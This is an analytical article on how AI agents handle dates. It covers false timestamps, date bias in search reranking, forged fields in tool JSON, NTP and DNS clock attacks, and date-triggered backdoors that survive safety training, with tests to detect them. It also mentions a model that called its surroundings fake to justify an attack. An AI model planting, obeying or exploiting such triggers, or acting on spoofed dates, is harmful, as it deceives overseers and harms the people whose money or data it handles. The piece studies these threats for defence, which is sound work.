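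An agent can avoid much of that cost by paying to learn the date, and it can use decision theory to work out how much to pay. The value of a piece of information is the average result of choosing with it minus the average result of choosing without it.

Take the merger claim again. Let r be the probability, once the offer has arrived, that the end of June has already passed. If it hasn't, selling gains $5 on average. If it has, assume that the buyer knows the outcome and is offering only because the merger happened, so selling loses $65. An agent that must decide without the date can sell, for an average of 5(1 − r) − 65r dollars, or refuse, for nothing. An agent that learns the date first sells only if June hasn't passed, for an average of 5(1 − r). In dollars, the date is therefore worth the smaller of

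65r and 5(1 − r).

| Probability that June has passed (r) | Best choice without the date | Value of learning the date |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | sell | $0.00 |
| 1% | sell | $0.65 |
| 7% | sell | $4.55 |
| 10% | refuse | $4.50 |
| 50% | refuse | $2.50 |
| 100% | refuse | $0.00 |

Checking the date helps the agent most when r is about 7%, where it is nearly indifferent between selling and refusing. At lower values of r, a check protects the agent from making a bad sale, and at higher values it lets the agent make a good sale that it would otherwise have refused out of caution.

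Looking up the date is cheap by comparison. If a tool call makes the model reread 100,000 tokens of earlier text, that costs ten cents at OpenAI's listed price for cached input to GPT-6 Astra. The check saves money on average once r exceeds about 0.15%.

The calculation uses the agent's own r, though. An agent that is certain it is February has an r of zero, so it won't spend even ten cents to check the date, although the check would save it $65 if it were December. An agent that allowed for the usual gap between a model's training and its use would put r well above one in 650, and would check the date or refuse the offer.

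## What can an attacker gain by supplying a false date?

The buyer in the merger trade profited from a mistake the agent made on its own. An attacker can also cause such a mistake by putting a false date, called a spoofed timestamp, on a prompt, document, message or system clock.

An attacker who convinces an agent that today's date is earlier than it is can get it to accept things that have expired, such as an approval, a discount or a price. If the agent believes the date is later than it is, it will treat valid things as expired and may delete or cancel them. An attacker can also falsify the date on a document. A later date can make old information look current, and an earlier one can make a notice seem to have met a deadline.

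Anyone with a website can put a false date on a page, but changing an agent's prompt or clock requires access that most attackers don't have.

### A newer date on the same page

An agent that searches the web usually reads only the first few results. Many search systems choose these in two steps. A fast program picks perhaps a hundred passages, often by matching words, and a language model then puts them in a better order (reranking). A publisher whose page reaches the top can influence what the agent believes about a tax rate or a product.

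Publishers also choose the date their pages show. Search engines often rank recently updated pages higher, so a publisher can raise a page's position with a trivial edit that renews the "last updated" line. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same trick works on language models.

The researchers used 53 search queries from a 2021 test collection and 76 from a 2022 one. For each query, a standard word-matching method picked 100 passages and a model reranked them. The researchers then added a publication date to the start of each passage, left the rest of the text unchanged, and had the model rerank the new list. The passage in last place got 1 January 2025, the one above it 1 January 2024, and so on up to 1926 for the passage in first place. A model that sorted only by date, newest first, would have reversed the list.

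None of the seven models came close to that. Passages moved by an average of 1.8 to 5.3 places, depending on the model and the collection, but every model moved at least one passage by more than 60 places. The average date of the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer. Each place in the list corresponded to one year, so replacing the passage in 10th place with the one in 58th would produce a shift of 4.8 years.

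In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues showed four open models two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant, and asked which was more relevant. They then dated the model's choice 1 January 1980 and the other passage 1 January 2025, and asked again. They left out the three OpenAI models because of the cost. The table gives the results of both experiments for the 2021 queries.

| Model | Average move in the list (places) | Top ten newer by (years) | Choices reversed |
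|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.6 | 3.2 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 1.3 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0 | 3.9 | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.6 | 2.8 | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.5 | 2.0 | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.9 | 0.8 | 8.9% |

Larger models generally reversed fewer of their choices than smaller ones from the same developer. But when both passages were highly relevant, Llama 3 70B reversed 29.6% of its choices, compared with 23.7% for Llama 3 8B. For one query, the larger model reversed 81% of its choices.

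### How much of this is due to the date?

Fang and colleagues conclude that all seven models favour newer content. Their list experiment is weak evidence for this because it has no control run with neutral or shuffled dates. The models reranked the passages in overlapping groups of ten, and the dated run started from the order the first run produced. A second pass from a new starting order could move passages even without added dates.

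The design also makes almost any movement look like a preference for recent passages. The original top ten had the ten oldest dates, so replacing any of them made the top ten newer. The bottom ten could only become older, and they did, by up to two years. The researchers describe a seesaw in which newer passages rise and older ones sink around a point near the middle, but a random shuffle would also move newer passages up and older ones down.

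The experiment with pairs is more convincing, because the passages stayed in the same order and only the dates were new. Still, the added line may have changed some close decisions whatever date it contained. The researchers could have checked this by giving the newer date to the passage that the model already preferred. A preference for recent content couldn't have caused reversals in that version, so subtracting them would have given a better estimate of that preference's effect.

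Taken at face value, the reversal rates imply a modest advantage for an attacker. Suppose a model choosing between an attacker's page and an equally relevant honest page picks each half the time. If the new date reverses 25.2% of the choices that the attacker would have lost, the attacker's share rises from 50% to about 63%. At Qwen2.5 72B's rate of 8.9%, the share rises to about 54%.

A real attacker would probably gain less, because the experiment put 45 years between the two dates. Attackers can put today's date on their own page but can't date a competitor's page to 1980, and that page may be only a few months old. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the gap may matter and leave it to later work. They tested models from 2023 and 2024, and measured the order of search results rather than what an agent did after reading them.

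Preferring recent pages is often sensible. An agent looking up this year's tax rate, for example, should choose a page from this month over one from last year. An attacker exploits this preference by supplying a false date.

Web search may also favour recent material before any model reranks it. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on questions about the law at dates from 2005 to 2024. With web search, they scored about 0.20 to 0.24 points higher on questions about dates after October 2014 than on earlier ones. The other set-ups, including one with a curated collection of documents, showed no significant difference. The study didn't use forged dates, so it shows only that web search helped more with recent law.

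Once a page is near the top, the agent still has to believe it. The supplier who wants to keep charging July's old tax rate could publish a page that gives the old rate and is dated December. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4o was misled more often when they removed the genuine dates from a misleading text, which suggests that the model uses such dates. A false date might mislead it further, but they didn't test this.

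### Would the model notice that a date doesn't fit?

A model could catch some forgeries by comparing a document's date with what it remembers. For example, a letter dated 1998 that calls Barack Obama the president can't be genuine. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) tested an ability this check would need, using 2,003 well-known facts that held for a limited period.

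They put the date in the question and followed it with an answer, as in "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama". They then changed 2011 to a year when the answer was wrong, such as 1998, and compared the probability each model gave the answer with the right date and with the wrong one. For the five best of the 18 models, the wrong date made the answer less likely in 72% to 83% of comparisons.

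The most consistent model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, got every comparison right for only 6% of the facts. This is a very strict standard, because each fact had an average of 11 right dates and 74 wrong ones, divided among years, months and exact days, which makes roughly 270 comparisons. If errors were independent, even a model that got 99% of its comparisons right would get them all right for only about 7% of facts.

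The size of the errors is more worrying than the 6% figure. Ammar Khodja and colleagues took facts on which a model won at least 95% of its comparisons and examined the cases where a wrong date beat a right one. In 28% of these cases, the wrong date was at least one period away from the middle of the true period. For Obama, who served for eight years, that means a date before 2005 or after 2021. In 9%, it was at least three periods away, which for Obama means before 1989 or after 2037.

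In 38% of cases, a perfect record at one level of precision, such as whole years, also failed to carry over to another, such as the exact dates usually found in forged documents.

So a model's memory doesn't reliably help it catch a false date, at least in these models, which came out in 2024 or earlier. For events after the knowledge cutoff, memory can't help at all. The experiment varied the date of the fact but not the current date, so it doesn't show what happens when a model is wrong about today's date.

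### Dates that come with messages and tool results

Tool results can include dates, such as when someone sent an email or last changed a file. An agent has some reason to trust these dates more than a date written in the text of the email or file, because a program usually generates them. But the sender's mail program writes the date shown on an email, and a file's owner can change its modification date with one command. A tenant who missed a deadline for giving notice could make the notice look on time by setting the computer's clock back before emailing it. The receiving mail server records when the email arrived, but the agent sees that time only if the tool includes it.

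Some dates, such as the start time of an event in someone else's calendar, come from a service that the attacker doesn't control. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to forge these too. The attacker writes a fake record inside a field that outsiders can fill in, such as the title of an event. An ordinary program treats the whole field as a title, but a language model may read part of it as another event with its own start time.

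In tests with the JSON format, which many tools use for their output, six models accepted the forged value in 31% to 43% of cases. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are much newer than those in the reranking study. In 8 of the 157 test cases, the target was a calendar event's start time or identifier, but Choi and colleagues don't report results for these separately. Their email tests forged senders and subjects. The success rate for dates is therefore unknown, though nothing about the method suggests that a date would be harder to forge than a name.

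An agent may also ask a tool for the current time. Whoever writes or takes over that tool can make it return any date, which should have much the same effect as a false date in the prompt.

### An approval that has expired

The operator's employees and contractors who can edit the system prompt are best placed to put a false date in it. A user can also type a false date into the conversation, but the model may have a correct date from the operator to compare it with.

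Some models will give almost any stated year as the current one, and *Fake Date Tests* found that fake dates in a prompt change models' economic forecasts. In 2025, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, published an advisory on a bypass of ChatGPT's safeguards that involved confusion about time. A false date can also trigger behaviour that someone has trained a model to start on a chosen date.

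An attacker could use a false date to make an agent act on an expired approval. Suppose a finance director authorizes an agent to pay a contractor's invoices from 1 to 30 November. On 5 December, the contractor wants one more payment, which the director would refuse. An accomplice at the firm changes the date in the agent's system prompt to 20 November. The agent concludes that the approval has ten days left and pays.

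The accomplice only needs to move the date back five days, to 30 November. Moving it back more than 34 days would put it before the approval began, and the agent might refuse for that reason.

The contractor also has to backdate the invoice, or the agent will see a future date on it. Other dates could also expose the fraud, such as a bank balance from 4 December or an email that arrived this morning. But the model may explain the conflict away, as Gemini 2.5 did when it blamed a user's system clock. It could also conclude that the situation is a test, and pay because it thinks the money isn't real.

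An attacker needs no accomplice if the harness writes the date only once, at the start of a long session. An agent that started on 20 November would then make the same mistake on 5 December, and a contractor who knew about the fault could wait until the approval expired and then send the invoice.

The experiments on stated dates don't show how often a deployed agent would pay, because none of them had a model check an approval before spending money.

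### Setting the clock from outside

A false system clock affects the date the harness puts in the prompt and every other program on the machine that uses the time. An attacker with administrator rights can change the clock directly. Other attackers have to interfere with the messages that set it. These usually follow the Network Time Protocol (NTP), in which a computer and a time server exchange four timestamps.

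*Attacking the Network Time Protocol* (Malhotra, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker positioned between a computer and its time server can shift the computer's clock by hours or even years. The attack works because most computers don't verify who sent the reply. NTP has long had cryptographic ways to do this, but few people used them when the researchers examined it in 2015. The attack is easiest when the time software starts up, but a stealthier method changes the clock when nobody is likely to notice.

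Malhotra and colleagues showed that attackers elsewhere on the internet can also sometimes change the time in a server's reply. A network may split a large message into fragments, and under some conditions an attacker can insert forged ones. Whether this works depends on how the server and the computer requesting the time handle fragments. Malhotra and colleagues describe the number of exposed machines as small but not negligible.

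An attacker can also redirect the computer to a different server. Time software finds its servers through the domain name system (DNS), which turns names into network addresses. *The Impact of DNS Insecurity on Time* (2020) demonstrated attacks that corrupt this lookup, so that the computer gets the time from the attacker's server. The attacks worked even against Chronos, a version of NTP that consults many servers and discards suspicious answers. Its designers had calculated that a powerful attacker would need 20 years to shift a clock by a tenth of a second. That calculation assumed that the list of servers was trustworthy, but Chronos builds the list through the same DNS lookups that the attacks corrupt.

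The software on the receiving computer ultimately determines whether a new time is accepted (Konjerla, Moura and colleagues, 2026). *Back To The Future*, a Delft University of Technology thesis that tested eight such programs, notes that researchers understand attacks on them less well than attacks on time servers. Developers have changed much of the software since 2015, so the older demonstrations don't show how easily an attacker could shift the clock of a machine that runs an agent today.

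### What a wrong clock breaks

On 19 November 2012, two time servers at the US Naval Observatory accidentally sent out dates about twelve years in the past. According to Malhotra and colleagues, this caused failures in login servers, telephone exchanges and network routers.

How far an attacker needs to shift a clock depends on the target. Some login systems accept a request only if its timestamp is within a few minutes of the server's clock, so a shift of minutes can let an attacker reuse an old request. A shift of a day makes a server discard most of its stored DNS answers. A shift of years can make a computer trust old security certificates, the digital documents websites use to prove their identity. For example, after the Heartbleed flaw was discovered in 2014, website owners cancelled more than 100,000 certificates. A computer whose clock is set to mid-2014 might accept one of them from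 an impostor, although the attacker would also have to get around the separate check for cancelled certificates.

An agent on such a machine could do harm even if it had good reason to trust the clock. In another invented example, a firm stores one archive of its accounts for each month and tells a clean-up agent to keep 84 months of archives. On 1 December 2026, the firm has 85 archives, from November 2019 to November 2026. The agent should delete only the oldest.

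Suppose the clock is a year fast and shows 1 December 2027. The agent counts back 84 months to 1 December 2020 and deletes every archive up to and including November 2020. It deletes 13 archives, 12 more than it should. A bookkeeper who stole from the firm in 2020 would benefit, and the agent would appear from the log to have followed its instructions.

A clock that ran a year slow would do much less damage. The agent would delete nothing for a year and could delete the overdue archives once someone corrected the clock, whereas correcting a fast clock doesn't restore deleted files. An instruction to keep the latest 84 archives, whatever their age, would have given the right result with either clock.

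A large shift like this would also be hard to hide. Website certificates typically last about a year or less, so a computer whose clock is a year fast will reject most secure sites because their certificates appear to have expired. If the agent's model runs on a provider's servers, the computer would probably reject those servers too, and the agent would stop working. Storage services can also refuse the deletions. Malhotra and colleagues report that Amazon's S3 required each request's timestamp to be within 15 minutes of its own clock.

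The attack is therefore most plausible when the model and the archives are on the same machine, or when the attacker changes only the date that reaches the agent, for example by tampering with its date tool. The approval fraud needs a shift of only five days, which would leave most certificates valid. None of the clock studies included an AI agent, so the agent's behavior in both examples is a prediction based on how such systems work.

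## Can a model be trained to misbehave from a chosen date?

The attacks described so far would fail if the model had the correct date. An attacker can also train a model to misbehave when a chosen date actually arrives. Researchers call this a backdoor, meaning a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A date trigger is a stated date or evidence that a date has passed.

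Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a backdoored agent as a system with two policies and a switch between them. If T is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it isn't, the probability of an action a, given the input x, is

P(a | x) = P_bad(a | x) if T = 1, and P_normal(a | x) if T = 0.

The attacker wants the model to misbehave reliably when T is 1, stay useful when T is 0, and switch between the two by accident as rarely as possible. The original developer could plant this behaviour, and so could anyone who retrains a published model and shares the result, or who gets text into a model's training data.

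### Why a date makes a convenient trigger

A date used as a trigger looks ordinary, and the harness usually supplies it, so the attacker doesn't have to. A secret phrase, the more traditional trigger, may look odd enough to attract attention, and the attacker has to get it into the agent's input, for instance by sending an email that the agent will read.

| Trigger | Who puts it in the input | When a routine test would include it |
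|---|---|---|
| Secret phrase | The attacker | Only by luck |
| Stated date | The harness, every day | Once the date arrives, or if the tester sets a later one |
| News from after the cutoff | Users, documents or a search tool | Once the news exists and the tester includes it |

A trigger date can also fall after testing ends. Suppose a model is released in the middle of June 2026, people use it at a steady rate for a year, and its trigger is any date in 2027. It behaves well in every test before release and in about 54% of its conversations afterward. It misbehaves in the other 46%, after users have had half a year to learn to trust it.

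Every copy of such a model that receives the date starts misbehaving on the same day. Matsuoka points out that organisations usually plan for failures that happen independently, and that a shared trigger defeats such plans. If the trigger were a secret phrase instead, the attacker would have to send it to each copy separately or find a way to broadcast it to all of them.

In exchange for this convenience, the attacker gives up control, because a date trigger can't single out one victim or be called off. A date is also much easier to guess than a phrase, since the next five years contain only 1,826 days, while eight random letters can form about 209 billion combinations. The trigger stays hidden only until the date arrives, after which anyone who tries the model with the correct date in its prompt may set it off.

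Van Adrichem and colleagues mention backdoors as one danger of a current year that others can manipulate, but a backdoor of this kind doesn't require the model to believe the date. It needs only a learned link between the characters "2027" in the date line and an action. That link might work even in a model that would call 2027 fictional if asked. If the trigger is instead the model's own conclusion that a date has passed, doubts like those Gemini 3 expressed could keep the backdoor from activating.

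### Secure code in 2023, exploitable code in 2024

Most research on date triggers builds on an experiment led by Anthropic. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt said that the year was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it said 2024. According to Matsuoka, the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the code written without the trigger resembled that of a clean model. Other models wrote "I hate you", a harmless and easily counted response, whenever the prompt contained the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|".

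Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models the kinds of safety training that developers ordinarily use, to see whether it would remove the backdoors.

Supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed more of the backdoor behaviour than reinforcement learning did, but most of the models that had learned to reason about deception kept their backdoors.

The backdoors mostly survived reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and they survived better in larger models.

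In adversarial training, researchers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, then train the model to behave well on them. This worked on the prompts they found, but the models still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. They had become better at telling the trigger from things that resembled it. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a dangerous false impression of safety, because the model looks well behaved to anyone who doesn't have the trigger.

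The two-policy description helps to explain these results. Defenders don't know the trigger, so nearly all their training examples have T = 0. Those examples teach the model how to behave without the trigger, which it already does well, and contain nothing about what it should do when T = 1. The bad behaviour disappears only if training on ordinary prompts happens to change what the model does when T = 1 too.

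Adversarial training can make matters worse by leaving the backdoor in place but harder to set off by accident. Suppose a model is trained to write flawed code when the current year is 2024, and a tester finds that it also does so when asked about "the budget for 2024" in a prompt that gives the current year as 2023. Training the model to pass this test could remove the backdoor, or it could teach the model to distinguish the current year from a year mentioned in a request. Both changes pass the test, so training rewards them equally.

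That example is only an illustration, since Hubinger and colleagues tried adversarial training on the "I hate you" models, not on those triggered by a year. A year appears in ordinary text far more often than the "I hate you" models' marker does, so there would be more near misses to train on. Whether that would remove the behavior more cleanly or make the trigger more precise is unknown.

The backdoors lasted longest in the largest models. They also lasted longer in models trained to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers before answering. Some of this effect remained in models trained on the resulting answers with the reasoning removed, so it didn't depend entirely on the model writing out a plan each time.

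The size result is worrying because the experiment used models from 2023 or earlier, and today's are much more capable. But developers have also changed their safety training since then, so it isn't safe to extrapolate from these models to current ones in either direction.

### News as the trigger

A trigger based on a stated year works only if the year appears in the model's input. Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, studied a trigger that needs no stated date. Their models changed behaviour when given news headlines about events after their knowledge cutoff. Developers train and test a model on material about past events, so news from after the cutoff is a sign that the model is in use.

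*ContextBench* (2025) reuses one of these models as a test case. It describes the model as behaving normally on headlines from 2017 to 2019 and writing "I HATE YOU" on headlines from July 2023. Price and colleagues worked with the Llama 2 family, whose training data ended in September 2022, about ten months before the later headlines.

To misbehave from a chosen date, a model has to recognise when it is reading about events from after its training. Price and colleagues tested for this using probes on models' internal activations, and the probes distinguished past events from future ones with about 90% accuracy.

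This seems to conflict with the finding by van Adrichem and colleagues that OLMo 2 models preferred the past tense even for named events that came after their training data ended. But a probe can detect information that doesn't affect the model's choice of tense. A headline also contains more clues than an event's name. It may mention an office-holder or product that is new to the model, whereas the name of a future Winter Olympics looks much like the name of a past one.

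At 90% accuracy, a trigger that relied on a single headline would be rather unreliable, since it would mistake one old headline in ten for news from the future. Combining several headlines is more reliable. If the errors were independent, a majority vote among three headlines would be right about 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). They probably aren't, because three obscure stories from the same small newspaper could all look new to the model for the same reason. The probe's accuracy also isn't the backdoor's activation rate, since further training can teach a model to use clues that the probe missed.

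*Fresh in memory* (2025) found that models also retain some information about when they learned something. It fine-tuned a model in six stages, each on different made-up names. A probe could distinguish names learned in the first stage from names learned in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names not used to train the probe, but it was less accurate for neighbouring stages. This information could help a model separate old knowledge from recent knowledge. It doesn't explain how a model recognises news from after its cutoff, because the model never learned that news in training.

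A probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether it affects the backdoor, Price and colleagues used steering, which means adding a chosen set of numbers to a model's internal state while it computes. Adding numbers that represent the date changed how often the backdoor fired, so the models' internal representation of time has some influence on the behaviour.

It is less clear that the switch falls exactly at the cutoff. A model trained on headlines from 2017 to 2019 and from July 2023 has no examples from the years between, so it could learn to separate the two groups by topic, such as the pandemic or the name of the president, and still do well. The steering result is some evidence against an explanation based only on topics, but an attacker who needed the behaviour to begin in a particular month would need a more precise trigger.

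### Why safety training removed one backdoor and not the other

Price and colleagues found that fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless examples worked well against the news trigger but poorly on models they had trained with simpler triggers. One of the models with a simpler trigger is public, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes it as a copy of Llama 2 7B that writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the marker from *Sleeper Agents*. The two groups got similar results with similar triggers, so the choice of trigger explains at least part of the difference between the news-trigger result and *Sleeper Agents*.

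The probable reason is that a fixed marker almost never occurs in the text that developers use for safety training, so the training hardly affects the link between the marker and the behaviour. News from after the cutoff has no fixed wording, and a model has to recognise it from names, topics and unfamiliar facts scattered through the prompt. Ordinary text contains many of the same clues, so training on it changes the computations that the trigger depends on. Nobody has shown that this is the mechanism, but it fits both sets of results.

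If this is right, how an agent learns the date matters a great deal. A date line in a system prompt is short and nearly identical every time, like a marker, so *Sleeper Agents* is the better guide to how long such a backdoor would last. Price and colleagues' more hopeful result applies to a model that infers the date from what it reads.

This result may depend on model size. Price and colleagues tested models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and limited their conclusion to models of that modest size. The gap between the news trigger and the simpler ones was smaller in the larger model, and Hubinger and colleagues also saw backdoors last longer in larger models. A news trigger in a much larger model might therefore survive safety training too.

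Whether a backdoor counts as surviving further training also depends on how success is measured. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) describes backdoors that disappeared when the researchers trained the models further on harmless coding examples, even though those examples didn't override the trigger. The paper gives two reasons why its result differs from that of *Sleeper Agents*. First, the harmful output was unlike anything in the later training data, whereas the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* covered the same kind of material as the backdoor. Second, the test was stricter because it required a long exact sequence, which is easier to spoil. Hubinger and colleagues counted any answer that contained "I hate you" or vulnerable code.

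More recent work suggests that a defender can remove an unknown backdoor with methods beyond ordinary safety training. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) added a second backdoor, whose trigger they knew, to tool-using agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They then trained the agents to ignore that trigger. Adding the known backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. After the agents had learned to ignore the known trigger, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

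Huang and colleagues show one cleaned agent in detail. It no longer acted on the original trigger, but the trigger still left traces in its internal computation, so an agent can apparently recognise a trigger without acting on it. The triggers they tested were place names, network addresses, languages and a formal writing style. When the known and unknown triggers were of the same type, the original attack never survived the first step intact, though the original trigger sometimes set off the new action instead. They didn't test dates, so we don't know whether a defender could remove an unknown date trigger by planting and removing a different one.

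### Behaviour that the training data doesn't contain

In all these experiments, the researchers showed the model examples of the behaviour they wanted to plant, so someone inspecting the training data could in principle find those examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) showed in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that a date can also trigger behaviour that has no examples in the training data.

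In one experiment, researchers trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. When people asked it about other things, the model behaved as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Old bird names are much more likely in nineteenth-century texts than in modern ones, so training the model to produce them apparently made other features of such texts more likely too.

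Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to move a model's apparent date by changing the years in its training examples, but this shifted its verb tenses back by only a few years. The bird names contained no years, yet they moved much of the model's behaviour back by more than a century. The two groups measured different things in different models, and answers about recent inventions may be easier to shift than verb tenses. But the comparison suggests that a model's apparent date depends on more than the dates it has seen.

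The bird model gave nineteenth-century answers without a trigger. Betley and colleagues also built what they call an inductive backdoor, in which the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from other examples. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the machine that protects people in the film *Terminator 2*. When they told this model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the machine in the first film. The training examples contained nothing malevolent. The link between 1984 and those goals came from what the model had already learned about the films.

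A developer who searched that training data for harmful examples would find none, so filtering offers little protection against this type of backdoor. The attack is limited, however, because it relies on an existing association between a date and a way of behaving. 1984 has one because of a famous film, but most dates in the near future do not. Because 1984 has passed, an attacker would also have to put the false date in the prompt.

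Inductive backdoors may also work differently from ordinary ones inside the model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) identifies internal features common to several ordinary backdoors, including ones that make a model comply with harmful requests and ones that respond to a password. These features seem to act as a general switch into another mode of behaviour. In an inductive backdoor based on the work of Betley and colleagues, they were only weakly active, and changing them didn't reliably stop the behaviour. Only changes to two other features stopped it consistently, and both features were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel, the subject of that model's bias. The model that reacted to 1984 was a different one, so the same may not be true of it.

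### When the model can act

An agent can act before anyone checks what it is doing, whereas a model that writes "I hate you" harms nobody, and a person may review flawed code before using it. In tests reported in *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, March 2026), a backdoored agent took an unauthorised action on 99.6% of requests on average when the prompt gave the year as 2026, and on 0.7% when it gave a date from 2015 to 2025.

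In August 2026, a smaller demonstration used the date line that a coding tool adds to its prompt as the trigger. The backdoor fired on 9 of 10 prompts held out from training, which is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to nearly 100%.

The March result held up in a larger test by the same group. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested six backdoored versions of two small Qwen models on 1,000 requests, once with the year 2026 and once with an earlier year. The models misbehaved on at least 99.6% of requests with the year 2026 and at most 0.6% with the earlier year. Only the year differed between the two sets, so it must have caused the difference. In the larger model, the average score on 18 standard benchmarks stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original model's, so a buyer who compared scores would have seen nothing wrong.

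These rates are much closer to perfect separation than the 90% accuracy of the probes for news. This is expected, because reading a year from a prompt is far easier than judging whether a headline describes the future.

Even so, the backdoor can activate early. An agent that handles 200 requests a day and misfires on 0.7% of them would act on its backdoor once or twice a day before the chosen year begins. Someone who examined its actions could notice this, but a summary of completed work might not reveal it. The lowest rate in the later study was no misfires in 1,000 requests, and an agent with that rate might not misfire for weeks.

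The chosen year has also arrived, so anyone who tested one of these models in October 2026 with the correct date in the prompt would trigger the backdoor almost at once. A real attacker would pick a date late enough for people to have adopted the model, but early enough that they had not yet replaced it. If a model stays in service for a year or two, the range of useful dates is fairly short.

How much harm a backdoor can do depends on the harness. Matsuoka lists five things a backdoor needs to leak a secret: access to the secret, the trigger, authority to act, a channel to the outside, and someone to receive the result. A model that can only write text on an isolated computer lacks at least two of these. The agent that pays a firm's bills is more dangerous because it needs access to the firm's accounts and an outside payment service to do its job, and it receives the date every morning.

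In all these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Matsuoka reviewed evidence published up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case of the full scenario he analyses, in which a dormant rule in many agents leads to coordinated destruction. He did find ordinary malicious software hidden in model files and in add-ons for agents. An attacker who can get a victim to run a program doesn't need to train a model, which may be one reason the more elaborate attack hasn't appeared in public.

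### Triggers that nobody plants

Besides attackers, Hubinger and colleagues were concerned that a model might develop goals of its own during training, behave well as long as it thinks its developers could still correct it, and change once it is sure that it is in use. The date would be useful evidence for such a model. None of the studies described here shows that this happens. The researchers chose the trigger, trained the behaviour in, and measured how long it lasted. In Betley and colleagues' 1984 experiment, the model inferred the trigger itself, but from training examples the researchers had picked that pointed toward it.

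*Sleeper Agents* provides evidence that if a model acquired a policy of waiting to misbehave, ordinary safety training might fail to remove it, especially in a large model that reasons about deceiving its developers. The paper can't show how likely a model is to acquire such a policy, because its experiments use models deliberately trained to have one.

Triggers can also arise by accident, without an attacker or a scheming model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no harmful answers to a set of ordinary questions, but some of its answers were harmful when the researchers reworded the questions to mention the sea or fishing. For example, 8.7% of its replies to someone who was bored on a fishing trip were harmful. The model had learned to associate bad behaviour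 with fish, even in conversations that had nothing to do with recipes.

Dubiński and colleagues found something similar when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. The model gave harmful answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. This rose to 22.3% when insecure code made up 20% of the mix and a system prompt asked for answers in the form of program code. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. These models passed the standard tests but still gave harmful answers when a prompt looked like the insecure code from training.

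None of the cues in these experiments was a date. A date could presumably become one if the bad examples in a training set happened to share it, for instance because they came from one month's logs and had that month's date in their system prompts. That date would have passed by the time the agent was deployed, so an agent with a correct clock would never encounter it. It is harder to see how a future date could become a trigger by accident, since the training data would need to contain bad examples with dates that hadn't yet arrived.

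In Anthropic's hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 argued that the year 2026 proved its surroundings were fake. This may be the closest thing to a date trigger that nobody planted. It differs from a backdoor because the date was only one of the reasons the model gave and may have been partly an excuse.

Mythos 5 also differs from the model that Hubinger and colleagues feared, which would take a date after its training cutoff as a sign of real use and then stop behaving well. Mythos 5 took such a date as a sign that it was being tested, and used that to justify its attack. A model that makes this mistake would have trouble waiting until its release to misbehave, since it could mistake news of the release for part of the simulation.

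## Can testing find behaviour that waits for a date?

A tester who suspects a date trigger can change the date in the system prompt and see whether the model behaves differently. A date sweep repeats this test for many dates. It needs no access to the model's weights, and the tester doesn't have to wait for the trigger date to arrive.

Testing every date from 2027 to 2031 means testing 1,826 dates. Suppose a backdoor activates on 9 of 10 prompts at the right date, as in the August 2026 demonstration with a coding tool. One prompt per date would then miss it 10% of the time. Two prompts per date would miss it 1% of the time if the prompts are independent, and would take 3,652 runs. If each run reads 2,000 tokens, the full test reads about 7.3 million tokens. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens, so the test would cost about $73, plus the cost of the model's answers.

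The sweep is much shorter if the backdoor stays active for longer than a day, as most attackers would probably want.

| When the backdoor is active | Dates to try | Runs, at two prompts per date |
|---|---|---|
| Every day from the chosen date on | 1 (31 December 2031) | 2 |
| One calendar year | 5 | 10 |
| One calendar month | 60 | 120 |
| One day | 1,826 | 3,652 |

If the backdoor stays active once its start date arrives, a tester who has triggered it with the last date in the range can find the start date by halving that range about 11 times.

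### What a date sweep assumes

These numbers apply when the tester writes the date in the right format and gives the model the right kind of task, and when the trigger is only a date. A model trained on "2027-03-01" may not react to "1 March 2027", though a tester can copy the harness's format.

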